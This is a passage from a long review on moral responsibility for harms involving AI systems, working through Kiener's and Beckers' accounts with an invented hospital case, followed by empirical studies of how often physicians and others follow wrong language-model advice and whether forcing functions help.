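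Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, makes the stronger claim that responsibility gaps in AI reduce to either the problem of many hands or collective agency. If AI systems are not moral agents, or are moral agents that cannot be responsible, we can assess only the contributions of the people involved, which is the problem of many hands. If AI systems are moral agents that can be responsible, he thinks we should understand them as part of a responsible collective. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* mentions a similar idea from Christian List, who suggests that an AI system might bear responsibility as an organisation does.

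Responsibility gaps can't always be reduced to the problem of many hands. Suppose a programmer collects her own data, trains a small model on it and uses it to steer a robot in her garden. She tests the robot thoroughly, but it injures a visitor in a way nobody could have foreseen. If there is a responsibility gap here, it arises even though only one person built and used the system. The reduction is more plausible for commercial language models, because many people write the training text, rate the outputs and build products on the result. Llorca Albareda himself names training data and the criteria used in training as new things that somebody has to be responsible for.

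### Too many responsible people

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that many people are usually responsible, and that the difficulty is dealing with them all. Matthias, by contrast, thought that learning machines could leave nobody responsible.

Kiener's argument depends on understanding responsibility as answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if others can reasonably ask her to explain and justify what she did. Kiener thinks she is answerable if she caused or helped cause the harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation, even if it is only that he did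 his best and could not have prevented it.

Almost everyone who builds, sells or uses an AI system has some obligation to guard against harm it might do, so when it harms someone, many of them are answerable. In the altered hospital case, where everyone took reasonable care, the doctor, the hospital and the vendor would all be answerable to the patient.

Kiener thinks this creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that somebody in a suitable position can volunteer to answer for what happened. If the head of the hospital does so, the patient can question her without treating her unjustly. But the dilemma may be less serious than he suggests. He also says that some people have a stronger obligation to answer than others, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. If so, the patient has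 a good reason to start with the doctor who sent him home rather than someone who rated the model's outputs two years earlier.

Even when many people share responsibility for a harm, that may not help its victims much. *Find the Gap*, a paper on responsibility and vulnerability, argues that the people involved in such systems are rarely in roles where those they harm can hold them to account. For example, a person who rated a model's outputs will probably never hear of a patient harmed by its advice.

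The more basic objection is that many people can be answerable for a harm without anyone being to blame. If a responsibility gap means that nobody is culpable, Kiener's argument doesn't close it. He replies that a gap exists only if responsibility is both missing and needed, and that once people answer properly for the harm they cause, it is unclear why we would also need blame. This is convincing when nobody was at fault, but Kiener accepts that blame may be appropriate when the inquiry finds that the vendor lied.

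### Why responsibility does not come in shares

Kiener argues that people do not divide responsibility between them, so the vendor's responsibility does not reduce the doctor's. This follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two snipers shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for his death and cannot use the other's presence as an excuse.

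Compensation does have to be divided. If the patient's losses come to £100,000 and the vendor pays £60,000, only £40,000 remains for others to pay, and courts have rules for dividing the cost. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* warns that when several parties are liable, some of them may escape liability entirely. That would be unfair to those who pay, but it would not make the others less morally responsible.

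One person's conduct can reduce another's blame by giving them an excuse. For example, a doctor may be less to blame for relying on an AI assistant if the vendor misled her about its accuracy. But the vendor's blame does not by itself reduce hers. If she had known the vendor was lying, the lie would not excuse her.

Responsibility is harder to divide when several contributions were all necessary. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software speeds up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather, and whose owner has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither would have caused the crash alone. The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that people are responsible in proportion to their causal contribution. Kiener points out that this can't mean each person is responsible for part of the outcome, because a death can't be divided. It might mean that each is responsible for the whole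 outcome to some degree, but the degree then depends on what causation is. If causing something means supplying the energy for it, each of two necessary contributors does less than either of two snipers whose bullets were each enough to kill a man. If it means making a difference, each contributor does more, because the outcome required them both, whereas the man would have died even if one sniper had held fire.

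### A formal definition

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) proposes an exact definition of responsibility that can be applied to such cases. Let a be a person's action, o the outcome, and Pr the probabilities she assigned before acting. Assuming she controlled her action, she is responsible for o if two conditions hold.

The causal condition is that the action a caused the outcome o. Beckers counts an action as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together guaranteed the outcome, either directly or through a chain of such links. There must also have been an alternative action that would not have led to the outcome by the same route. The clot in the man's lung and the doctor's decision to send him home together guaranteed that he would be at home with an untreated clot. The clot alone did not guarantee this, so the doctor's decision was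 a cause.

The epistemic condition, Beckers's version of the knowledge condition, is that there was an alternative action a′ for which one of these is true:

- Pr(o | do a) > Pr(o | do a′)
- Pr(o | do a) = Pr(o | do a′), and Pr(a causes o) > Pr(a′ causes o)

She believed that she could have made the outcome less likely, or that she could have made herself less likely to cause it without making the outcome more likely.

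The second possibility covers cases like a firing squad. If each soldier is certain that the others will shoot, none of them believes that holding fire would save the prisoner. A rule based only on the probability of the prisoner's death would hold nobody responsible, which Beckers regards as unacceptable. But avoiding causing a harm is secondary to making it less likely, as another of his examples shows. An assassin flips a switch that makes an explosion certain when it would otherwise have been 60% likely. Because of how the bomb is wired, this lowers from 60% to 40% the probability that his own choice causes the explosion. He is still plainly responsible if the bomb goes off.

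To measure how responsible someone is, Beckers compares what she did with her best alternative, a*. This is the action that she thought would make the outcome least likely. If several actions tie, it is the one least likely to cause the outcome. The degree of responsibility is

d = [Pr(o | do a) − Pr(o | do a*)] + α × max(0, Pr(a causes o) − Pr(a* causes o))

where α sets how much weight causation gets. Suppose each of the two snipers thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will fire. With α at zero, each has a degree of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which makes 1.8 in total. If each thinks the other is 90% likely to fire, both degrees fall to 0.1. The degrees are therefore not shares of a fixed amount.

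The example also shows a disagreement between Beckers and Zimmerman. On Beckers's measure, the first sniper is less responsible if they believe that somebody else will probably fire, though the mere presence of a second sniper does not reduce their responsibility. That belief seems a poor excuse for murder. A larger α reduces the belief's effect, since each sniper's degree of responsibility is then 0.1 + α, but Beckers does not say how large α should be.

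Beckers wants the definition of responsibility to apply to AI systems as well as people, and treats any action that results from a program running correctly as under the system's control. A language model has difficulty meeting the epistemic condition, because a token's probability is not a belief about what will happen to the patient. Even if a system met both conditions, it would be responsible only in a weak sense. Beckers says responsibility comes before blame, which also depends on how bad the outcome was and what drawbacks the alternatives had.

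### Four versions of the hospital case

To apply the definition to the doctor with invented figures, suppose that 200 of every 1,000 patients with this man's symptoms and history have a clot, and that a scan would find every clot. The assistant never suggests a clot when there isn't one, and it returns "pneumonia" for everyone else. The outcome is a patient going home with an undiagnosed clot, and α is zero.

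**The vendor hid a known error rate.** The vendor says that the assistant misses 2% of clots, which would be 4 of the 200. It would then return "pneumonia" for 804 patients, made up of those 4 and the 800 without clots. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" can therefore put the chance of a clot at 4 in 804, or about 0.5%. But the vendor's own tests showed that the assistant misses 30% of clots, or 60 of the 200, so the true chance is 60 in 860, or about 7%.

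The doctor's degree of responsibility is 0.005, because she believed a scan would have reduced the chance of a missed clot from 0.5% to zero. If the vendor knew that doctors would order scans once they saw the real figure, its degree is 0.06, because hiding the figure raised the number of missed clots from zero to 60 per 1,000 patients. The vendor also deserves most of the blame. At another hospital, where doctors scan all such patients, the vendor would not be responsible for any missed clots because it would not have caused any, but hiding the figure would still be wrong.

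**The hospital left no time to check.** Suppose the vendor disclosed the 30% figure, but the hospital gives doctors ten minutes per patient and no access to the scanner at night. The doctor knows there is a 7% chance of a clot. If she has no safer option, she does not meet the epistemic condition and her degree of responsibility is zero. The hospital's degree is 0.06 if its managers knew that a better schedule would let doctors scan these patients.

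In practice, she could probably have kept the man under observation until morning. Her degree would then be 0.07, higher than the hospital's, because she had seen the assistant's output and the managers had not. This seems the wrong way round if keeping him would have meant neglecting other patients. The definition leaves such trade-offs to a theory of blame, so her higher degree does not by itself show that she is more to blame than her managers. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues, about agent systems used on a large scale, that such failures are organisational, not technical, and that the remedy is to redraw the boundaries of responsibility. A better model would reduce the number of missed clots, but it would not give the doctor time to look for the rest.

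**The doctor ignored a contrary test result.** The assistant does miss only 2% of clots, and there was time for a scan. But an ultrasound of the man's heart showed a result twenty times as common in patients with clots as in those without. This raises the odds of a clot from 4:800 to 80:800, a chance of 80 in 880, or about 9%. If the doctor read the result, understood it and sent him home anyway, her degree is 0.09.

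But if the doctor never opened the file, she still believed the chance was 0.5%, so her degree of responsibility is only 0.005. The formula makes her less responsible because she was careless. Beckers introduces the epistemic condition in terms of what someone should have been able to foresee, but his formal version uses the probabilities the person actually assigned. It would fit the ordinary knowledge condition better if it used the probabilities a careful doctor would have assigned with the same file available. Her degree would then be 0.09 whether or not she read the result.

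**Everyone took due care.** The 2% figure is accurate and public, there was time for a scan, and no test pointed to a clot. The doctor's degree is still 0.005, because a scan would have removed the remaining risk. But doctors would have to scan about 200 such patients to find one clot, exposing people who didn't need a scan to radiation and delays. Her decision was reasonable and she deserves no blame, although on Kiener's view she still owes the patient an explanation.

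| Version | Doctor's degree | Other parties' degree |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor hid the error rate | 0.005 | Vendor 0.06 |
| Hospital left no time | 0, or 0.07 if she could have kept him in | Hospital 0.06 |
| Doctor ignored a test result | 0.09, or 0.005 if she never read it | Hospital 0 |
| Everyone took due care | 0.005 | Hospital 0 |

The hospital's zeros are based on the assumptions that it could only adopt the assistant or do without it, and that adopting it made missed clots less likely. If the hospital could also have required a scan for every such patient, its degree would be 0.004 (4 missed clots per 1,000). The result therefore depends on which alternatives one includes, and choosing the ones a hospital ought to have considered requires a moral judgment that the formula does not provide.

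The responsibility of the model's developer is harder to determine, since the developer may know nothing about this hospital or even about the vendor's product. Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, argue that developers cannot distinguish the foreseeable outputs of a neural network from the unforeseeable ones. This seems to make them responsible either for everything the network produces or for nothing. If human behaviour is equally hard to foresee, however, the problem is with the traditional idea of responsibility.

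But a developer can have partial knowledge, as the vendor in the first version did, and know how often a kind of error occurs without knowing when it will occur. A developer that has measured a similar weakness in its model and tells the vendor has done much of what we can expect of it. If it doesn't tell the vendor, its position is like that of the vendor that hid the error rate.

### Credit and blame

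Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that a person can deserve blame for using a bad output but little credit for using a good one. Carelessness is enough for blame, even if she meant no harm, but credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice, and a language model can produce a good answer without any of these from its user. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay deserves little credit if it is excellent, but he is responsible if it falsely accuses someone.

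The argument is based on general principles about blame and credit, not on an experiment. One way to test it is to vary both how carefully the doctor works and whether the output is right.

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it without checking | Little credit | Blame |
| She checks it carefully | Credit for her judgement | Little or no blame |

The asymmetry between credit and blame appears only when the doctor doesn't check the assistant's diagnosis. If she examines the patient, considers other diagnoses and then agrees with the assistant, she deserves some credit if the diagnosis is right and little or no blame if it is wrong. The article's title is therefore too broad, because using a language model entails the asymmetry only when the use is careless.

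It also matters whether credit and blame are for how someone acted or for what resulted. A doctor who accepts a correct diagnosis without checking it is as careless as one who does the same with a wrong diagnosis, and a supervisor could reasonably criticise both. Only the second is to blame for a patient's injury, so some of the difference in blame is due to luck.

The same asymmetry occurs without AI. A doctor who copies a diagnosis from a colleague's notes gets little credit if it is right but may be to blame if it is wrong. The credit for a correct diagnosis goes to the colleague. When a language model supplies the diagnosis, some credit may belong to the people who built the model or wrote the medical texts it learned from, but none of them diagnosed this patient.

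Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this to create "achievement gaps" at work, as skilled people move from producing texts and recommendations to supervising systems that produce them. The table suggests that whether a gap appears depends on what the supervision involves. A doctor who catches one of the assistant's rare mistakes has achieved something, perhaps something harder than making the diagnosis herself. If her schedule leaves her time only to approve its answers, she has little chance to earn credit but may still be blamed when one is wrong.

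## How often do people follow wrong advice from a model?

The doctor in the hospital case is harder to blame for accepting the assistant's diagnosis if most careful doctors would have accepted it too. Experiments give very different figures for how often people follow wrong advice. When people solving logic puzzles opened a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer about four times in five. Dermatologists who had already found the right answer gave it up about one time in three after receiving wrong advice. The researchers used different tasks and different ways of counting.

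### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own checking or contrary evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, defines two kinds of error that this bias can cause. An error of commission is adopting a wrong output without evaluating it critically, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The doctor makes an error of commission if she accepts "pneumonia" without considering other diagnoses. If the assistant also screens prescriptions for allergies, and she never opens the allergy record because the assistant gave no warning, she makes an error of omission.

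Complacency is failing to monitor a system closely enough because it seems to be working. A pilot who stops watching the altimeter is complacent even when the autopilot works perfectly. Someone who looks at the contrary evidence but gives it too little weight can show automation bias without being complacent.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In 1972, while the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were trying to find out why a landing-gear light had not come on, the autopilot stopped holding the plane's altitude. Nobody noticed the descent in time, and the plane crashed in the Florida Everglades. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, and researchers later looked for it in medicine. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from medical software made an incorrect clinical judgement 26%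 more likely.

There is less evidence on errors of omission. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the system failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they worked without it. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included an unusual number of errors.

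Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. To measure automation bias, they counted only the cases in which an expert was right at first and wrong after seeing wrong advice, because someone who errs after wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. The rate of such reversals was about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review had found in other medical fields.

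### Physicians and planted errors

In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in using AI would catch a language model's mistakes. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented patient cases and could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o if they wished. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either suggestions without errors or suggestions with clinically significant errors planted in three of the six cases. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the model.

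The physicians who received planted errors scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The difference is 11.6 points, or 14.0 after the trial's statistical adjustment. With only 44 people, one group may by chance have stronger physicians or complete easier cases, and adjustment can allow for this. The trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, planned a case-by-case comparison of one of the scores.

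An invented example shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose physicians with error-free advice score 94.9% on easy cases and 74.9% on hard ones, and planted errors lower both scores by 14 points. If half of the cases in the error-free group are easy, its average is 84.9%. If 62% of the cases in the group with planted errors are easy, its average is 73.3%. The averages differ by only 11.6 points, although the errors lower scores by 14 points on both kinds of case. The larger adjusted figure suggests that the group with planted errors had some similar advantage.

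Both figures are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

Sánchez points out that the trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it shows that training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice, but not whether training helped. The trial also had no group that worked without a model. It therefore shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but leaves open whether a model that makes these errors is worse than no model. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy on 72 physicians.

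An older experiment with radiologists has the same limitation. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

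| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. These differences include the benefit of right suggestions, so they overstate the harm of seeing a wrong suggestion instead of none.

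### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did include people who worked alone. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a coat and a hat cost £110 together and the coat costs £100 more than the hat, the hat seems to cost £10 but actually costs £5. Participants with access to a chatbot could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

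In the first experiment, the 121 people who worked alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. The 238 who had the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people who worked alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Two figures for how often participants followed wrong advice, about 73% and about 80%, are in circulation. Both are correct, but they cover different experiments:

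| Experiment and condition | Followed wrong advice after opening the chat |
|---|---|
| First experiment | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 80.0% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 57.7% |
| All three combined | 73.2% |

The combined figure is lower mainly because it includes the people in the third experiment who earned a bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. Both figures count only puzzles on which the participant opened the chat, as Shaw noted when he gave the 80% figure to Dolan (2026) for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it was set to be wrong, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798).

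Even this figure overstates how often the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one, because many people who followed it would have been wrong without it. The wrong advice was the answer that people find tempting anyway, and those who worked alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. If it affected only people who opened the chat, accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528) on the puzzles where they did so, which means that roughly one opening in four turned a right answer into a wrong one.

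Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that someone adopts an output with little scrutiny and stops thinking for themselves. They measure it by whether a participant gave the chatbot's wrong answer, which would also count someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The experiments clearly show that the advice changed people's answers, but they are weaker evidence that people had stopped thinking.

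### How accurate does a model have to be?

Because the first experiment measured accuracy without advice, with right advice and with wrong advice, we can calculate how reliable the chatbot had to be for access to help on average. Let U be accuracy without advice, R accuracy with right advice, W accuracy with wrong advice, and p the proportion of answers that the model gets right. Access helps if

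p × R + (1 − p) × W > U

which means that

p > (U − W) / (R − W)

Access to the model helps if the model is right more than 37.5% of the time, based on the rounded figures of 46%, 71% and 31% ((46 − 31)/(71 − 31) = 15/40). With the unrounded figures, the threshold is 36.2%.

| How often the model is right | Expected accuracy with access | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41.4% | −4.4 points |
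| 36.2% | 45.8% | 0 |
| 50% | 51.3% | +5.5 points |
| 90% | 67.1% | +21.3 points |

A chatbot that was wrong half the time therefore still helped on average. Participants working alone were right only 45.8% of the time. If they had followed advice blindly on a random selection of puzzles, the threshold would have equalled that figure. It was lower partly because they rejected wrong advice more often than right advice. They may also have opened the chat more often on puzzles they would otherwise have got wrong.

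The better people do on their own, the more accurate a model must be to help them. In the third experiment, participants with a bonus and feedback got 64.2% right without the chatbot, 81.0% when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The chatbot had to be right more than about 53% of the time to improve their results, so one that was right half the time did not help them. A specialist who diagnoses 90% of her patients correctly would probably need a much more accurate assistant than a trainee would.

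The calculation assumes that people would use the chatbot in the same way however reliable it was, but *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that they would not. In the study, 577 people saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors, and then said how much they would pay to use it on a task worth 50 cents if it succeeded. People who had seen more errors offered less. If people rely more on a more accurate model, they will gain more when it is right and lose more when it is wrong.

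The formula also assumes that errors fall on questions at random, as the researchers arranged in the experiment. A real model might fail mostly on questions that its users would have got right, in which case access would do more harm than the formula predicts. Access would do less harm if the model failed mostly on questions that everyone would get wrong anyway. The formula also assumes that the model's wrong answers are about as tempting as those in the experiment.

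Finally, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. That is reasonable for puzzles, but a missed blood clot is usually much worse than an unnecessary scan. An assistant could increase the number of correct diagnoses and still leave patients worse off if it prevented many harmless mistakes but caused a few fatal ones.

Following a model's advice is therefore not in itself a mistake. If the model is more accurate than someone who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, she will be right more often by always following it, even though some of the advice she follows will be wrong. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best thing to do. But a good general policy does not excuse ignoring a warning sign in a particular case, such as the recent knee operation in the hospital patient's notes.

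### Good advice that people reject

Doctors who can consult an excellent model do not automatically perform as well as the model, as they would if they simply followed its advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources, such as medical reference websites, and their median score was 76%. The others, using only the conventional resources, had a median of 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had prepared, had a median of 92%.

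The physicians may have asked GPT-4 poor questions or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a more favourable trial from the same year, in which AI support improved physicians' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. But physicians using the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

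Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the use of good and bad advice in the same experiment. They built CORA, a system that searches medical texts and answers with citations. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each, 736 decisions in all. The physicians answered alone, saw CORA's answer and sources, and could then change their minds. Nobody planted errors, so the wrong advice consisted of CORA's own mistakes. The published counts give this breakdown:

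| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 decisions | 48 decisions, in 17 of which the physician gave up the right answer |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 decisions, in 110 of which the physician corrected the answer | 44 decisions |

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They failed to use correct advice in 61 of the decisions where they needed it and gave in to wrong advice in 17, so they lost more right answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better on these questions by always following it.

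The rate at which wrong advice misleads physicians depends on which decisions are counted. The 17 reversals are 2% of all decisions, 3% of those in which the physician was right at first, and 35% of those in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The 35% figure best describes how vulnerable physicians are when CORA makes an error. The 2% figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how many patients might be affected, although the hospital would also need to count the mistakes that CORA prevented.

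The same people can trust bad advice and distrust good advice. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found both errors in physicians' judgements of one reasoning model, with 67 cases of trust in a wrong output and 37 of distrust in a right one. Both errors happen because people can't tell which outputs deserve trust.

People also respond too weakly to evidence of how reliable a system is. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants offered to pay for a tool's attempts at a task worth 50 cents. Those who had seen one error in ten attempts offered 27 cents on average, although an attempt was worth 45 cents at that success rate. Those who had seen five errors offered 21 cents, when an attempt was worth 25. Some of the caution may have been reasonable, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and might have doubted their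 own ability.

### Why people follow wrong advice

One proposed cause is limited attention. A doctor with a full waiting room has less time to look for evidence against a suggestion. But experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues found that it did not make pathologists reverse right judgements more often, although it made the resulting errors larger. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice. It did affect those who rejected the advice, who more often gave a different wrong answer than the right one.

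Trust in AI is a better predictor. In the first puzzle experiment, participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer once they had opened the chat. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so some participants may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. Among pathologists, those with more experience and those who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI system.

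People may also follow advice because checking it takes too much work. Sánchez uses this idea to explain why AI has helped more in finding abnormalities than in open-ended diagnosis. If software marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can recheck it in seconds, but checking a diagnosis proposed by a language model may take nearly as much work as making one from scratch. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

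In the third puzzle experiment, a bonus of 20 cents per right answer, entry in a $20 lottery and immediate feedback raised the proportion of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. This suggests that many participants could have checked the answers but hadn't thought it worth the effort. However, the feedback also showed them that the chatbot made mistakes, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of the money.

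Fluent wording is the cause most specific to language models. A wrong diagnosis from a language model can come with a confident, well-written explanation, whereas older medical software might have shown only a label. Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluency makes people more likely to accept errors. *AI Consilium* cites related experiments on explanations, including one in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis and another in which visual explanations did not protect clinicians against systematically biased advice.

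Citations may have a similar effect. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which sources looked supportive, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

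None of these causes, except perhaps fluency, is unique to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The doctor in the hospital case might have accepted "pneumonia" just as readily from a senior colleague, so her mistake does not necessarily show special deference to computers.

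### Planted errors and ordinary practice

By planting errors, researchers can decide at random who receives wrong advice and so show that the advice caused the mistakes. But to get enough errors to study, they plant far more than a good system would make. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the 40 test cases in the radiology experiment, half of the cases for one group in the physician trial, and about half of the answers in the puzzle experiments.

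*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with a much more accurate system. The system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%, while 477 readings changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one. If pathologists followed 80% of the wrong predictions, they would follow one in about 1.8% of readings. If the system were wrong half the time, they would follow a wrong prediction in 40% of readings at the same rate.

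The 80% itself might change, however, and it is hard to say in which direction. People who see an error in every other case have good reason to stay alert, while those who have seen a hundred right answers in a row may stop checking and miss a larger share of a much smaller number of errors. An hour-long experiment cannot show what happens after months with a reliable system.

Researchers also choose what the planted errors look like. Some real errors, such as a drug dose a hundred times too high, may be easier to notice than a tempting wrong answer to a logic puzzle. Others may be harder to notice because they depend on a detail that neither the model nor the doctor knows. The participants work on written cases, with no patient to harm. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, but she may also be tired and interrupted.

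Evidence from real clinics is scarcer, and one large trial found no sign that specialists copied a chatbot's reports. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. In two of the three groups, a chatbot interviewed patients before their appointments and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. A classification program did little better than chance at telling notes about these patients from notes about patients who had not used the chatbot, and separate comparisons of diagnoses, tests and treatment plans found no significant differences.

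Tao and colleagues go too far in calling this compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's assessments. A specialist who copies a correct diagnosis writes much the same note as one who reaches it independently, so copying could have gone undetected. The reports and the notes agreed on the diagnosis in about two-thirds of cases. The suggestions also presumably had some influence on the specialists, since 63 of the 111 named the preliminary diagnoses as one of the chatbot's most valuable features.

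The result is evidence against the idea that busy specialists will let a chatbot systematically change what they write. It doesn't show how they respond to a wrong report, because the comparison did not separate right reports from wrong ones. To find out, researchers would need to identify the wrong reports independently and check what each specialist did after reading them.

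## Does a human check prevent errors, and does it make the checker responsible?

Engineers use the term "human in the loop" for requiring a person to approve every output, an obvious way to catch wrong ones. The checker may approve a wrong output, or she may reject a right one and replace it with her own mistake. A remedy that only made doctors distrust the assistant would reduce the first kind of failure and increase the second, so experiments on remedies need to measure both.

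### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt quick judgements and make people think before deciding. Doctors used them long before language models existed, as checklists and pauses before a final diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

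When the AI system suggested a wrong ingredient, people who saw the suggestion at once chose it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing conditions. On the same questions, people with no AI system found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for those in the forcing conditions and 8% for those who saw the suggestion at once. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

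Accuracy over all the questions, however, was almost the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. Because the advice was right three-quarters of the time, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the questions with right advice from about 72% to about 67%. This estimate is rough, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. If it is correct, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the advice is right, so it reduces overall accuracy whenever the system is wrong less than about 21% of the time (5/24). A hospital whose assistant is wrong in 5% of cases might then make more mistakes with forcing, though forcing could still be worthwhile if the mistakes it prevented were the dangerous ones.

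Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their acceptance of wrong advice. One way to limit this problem is to slow people down only when they seem too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a 10-second pause for users with high trust and a different intervention for users with low trust. Using both produced the most accurate decisions and the least misplaced reliance overall. To use this approach, a hospital would need to estimate each doctor's trust as she works.

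In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether 70 American physicians did better when they saw the opinion of a version of GPT-4 before or after writing down their own answers. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Physicians who answered first were still willing to revise their answers after seeing the model's opinion, and their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

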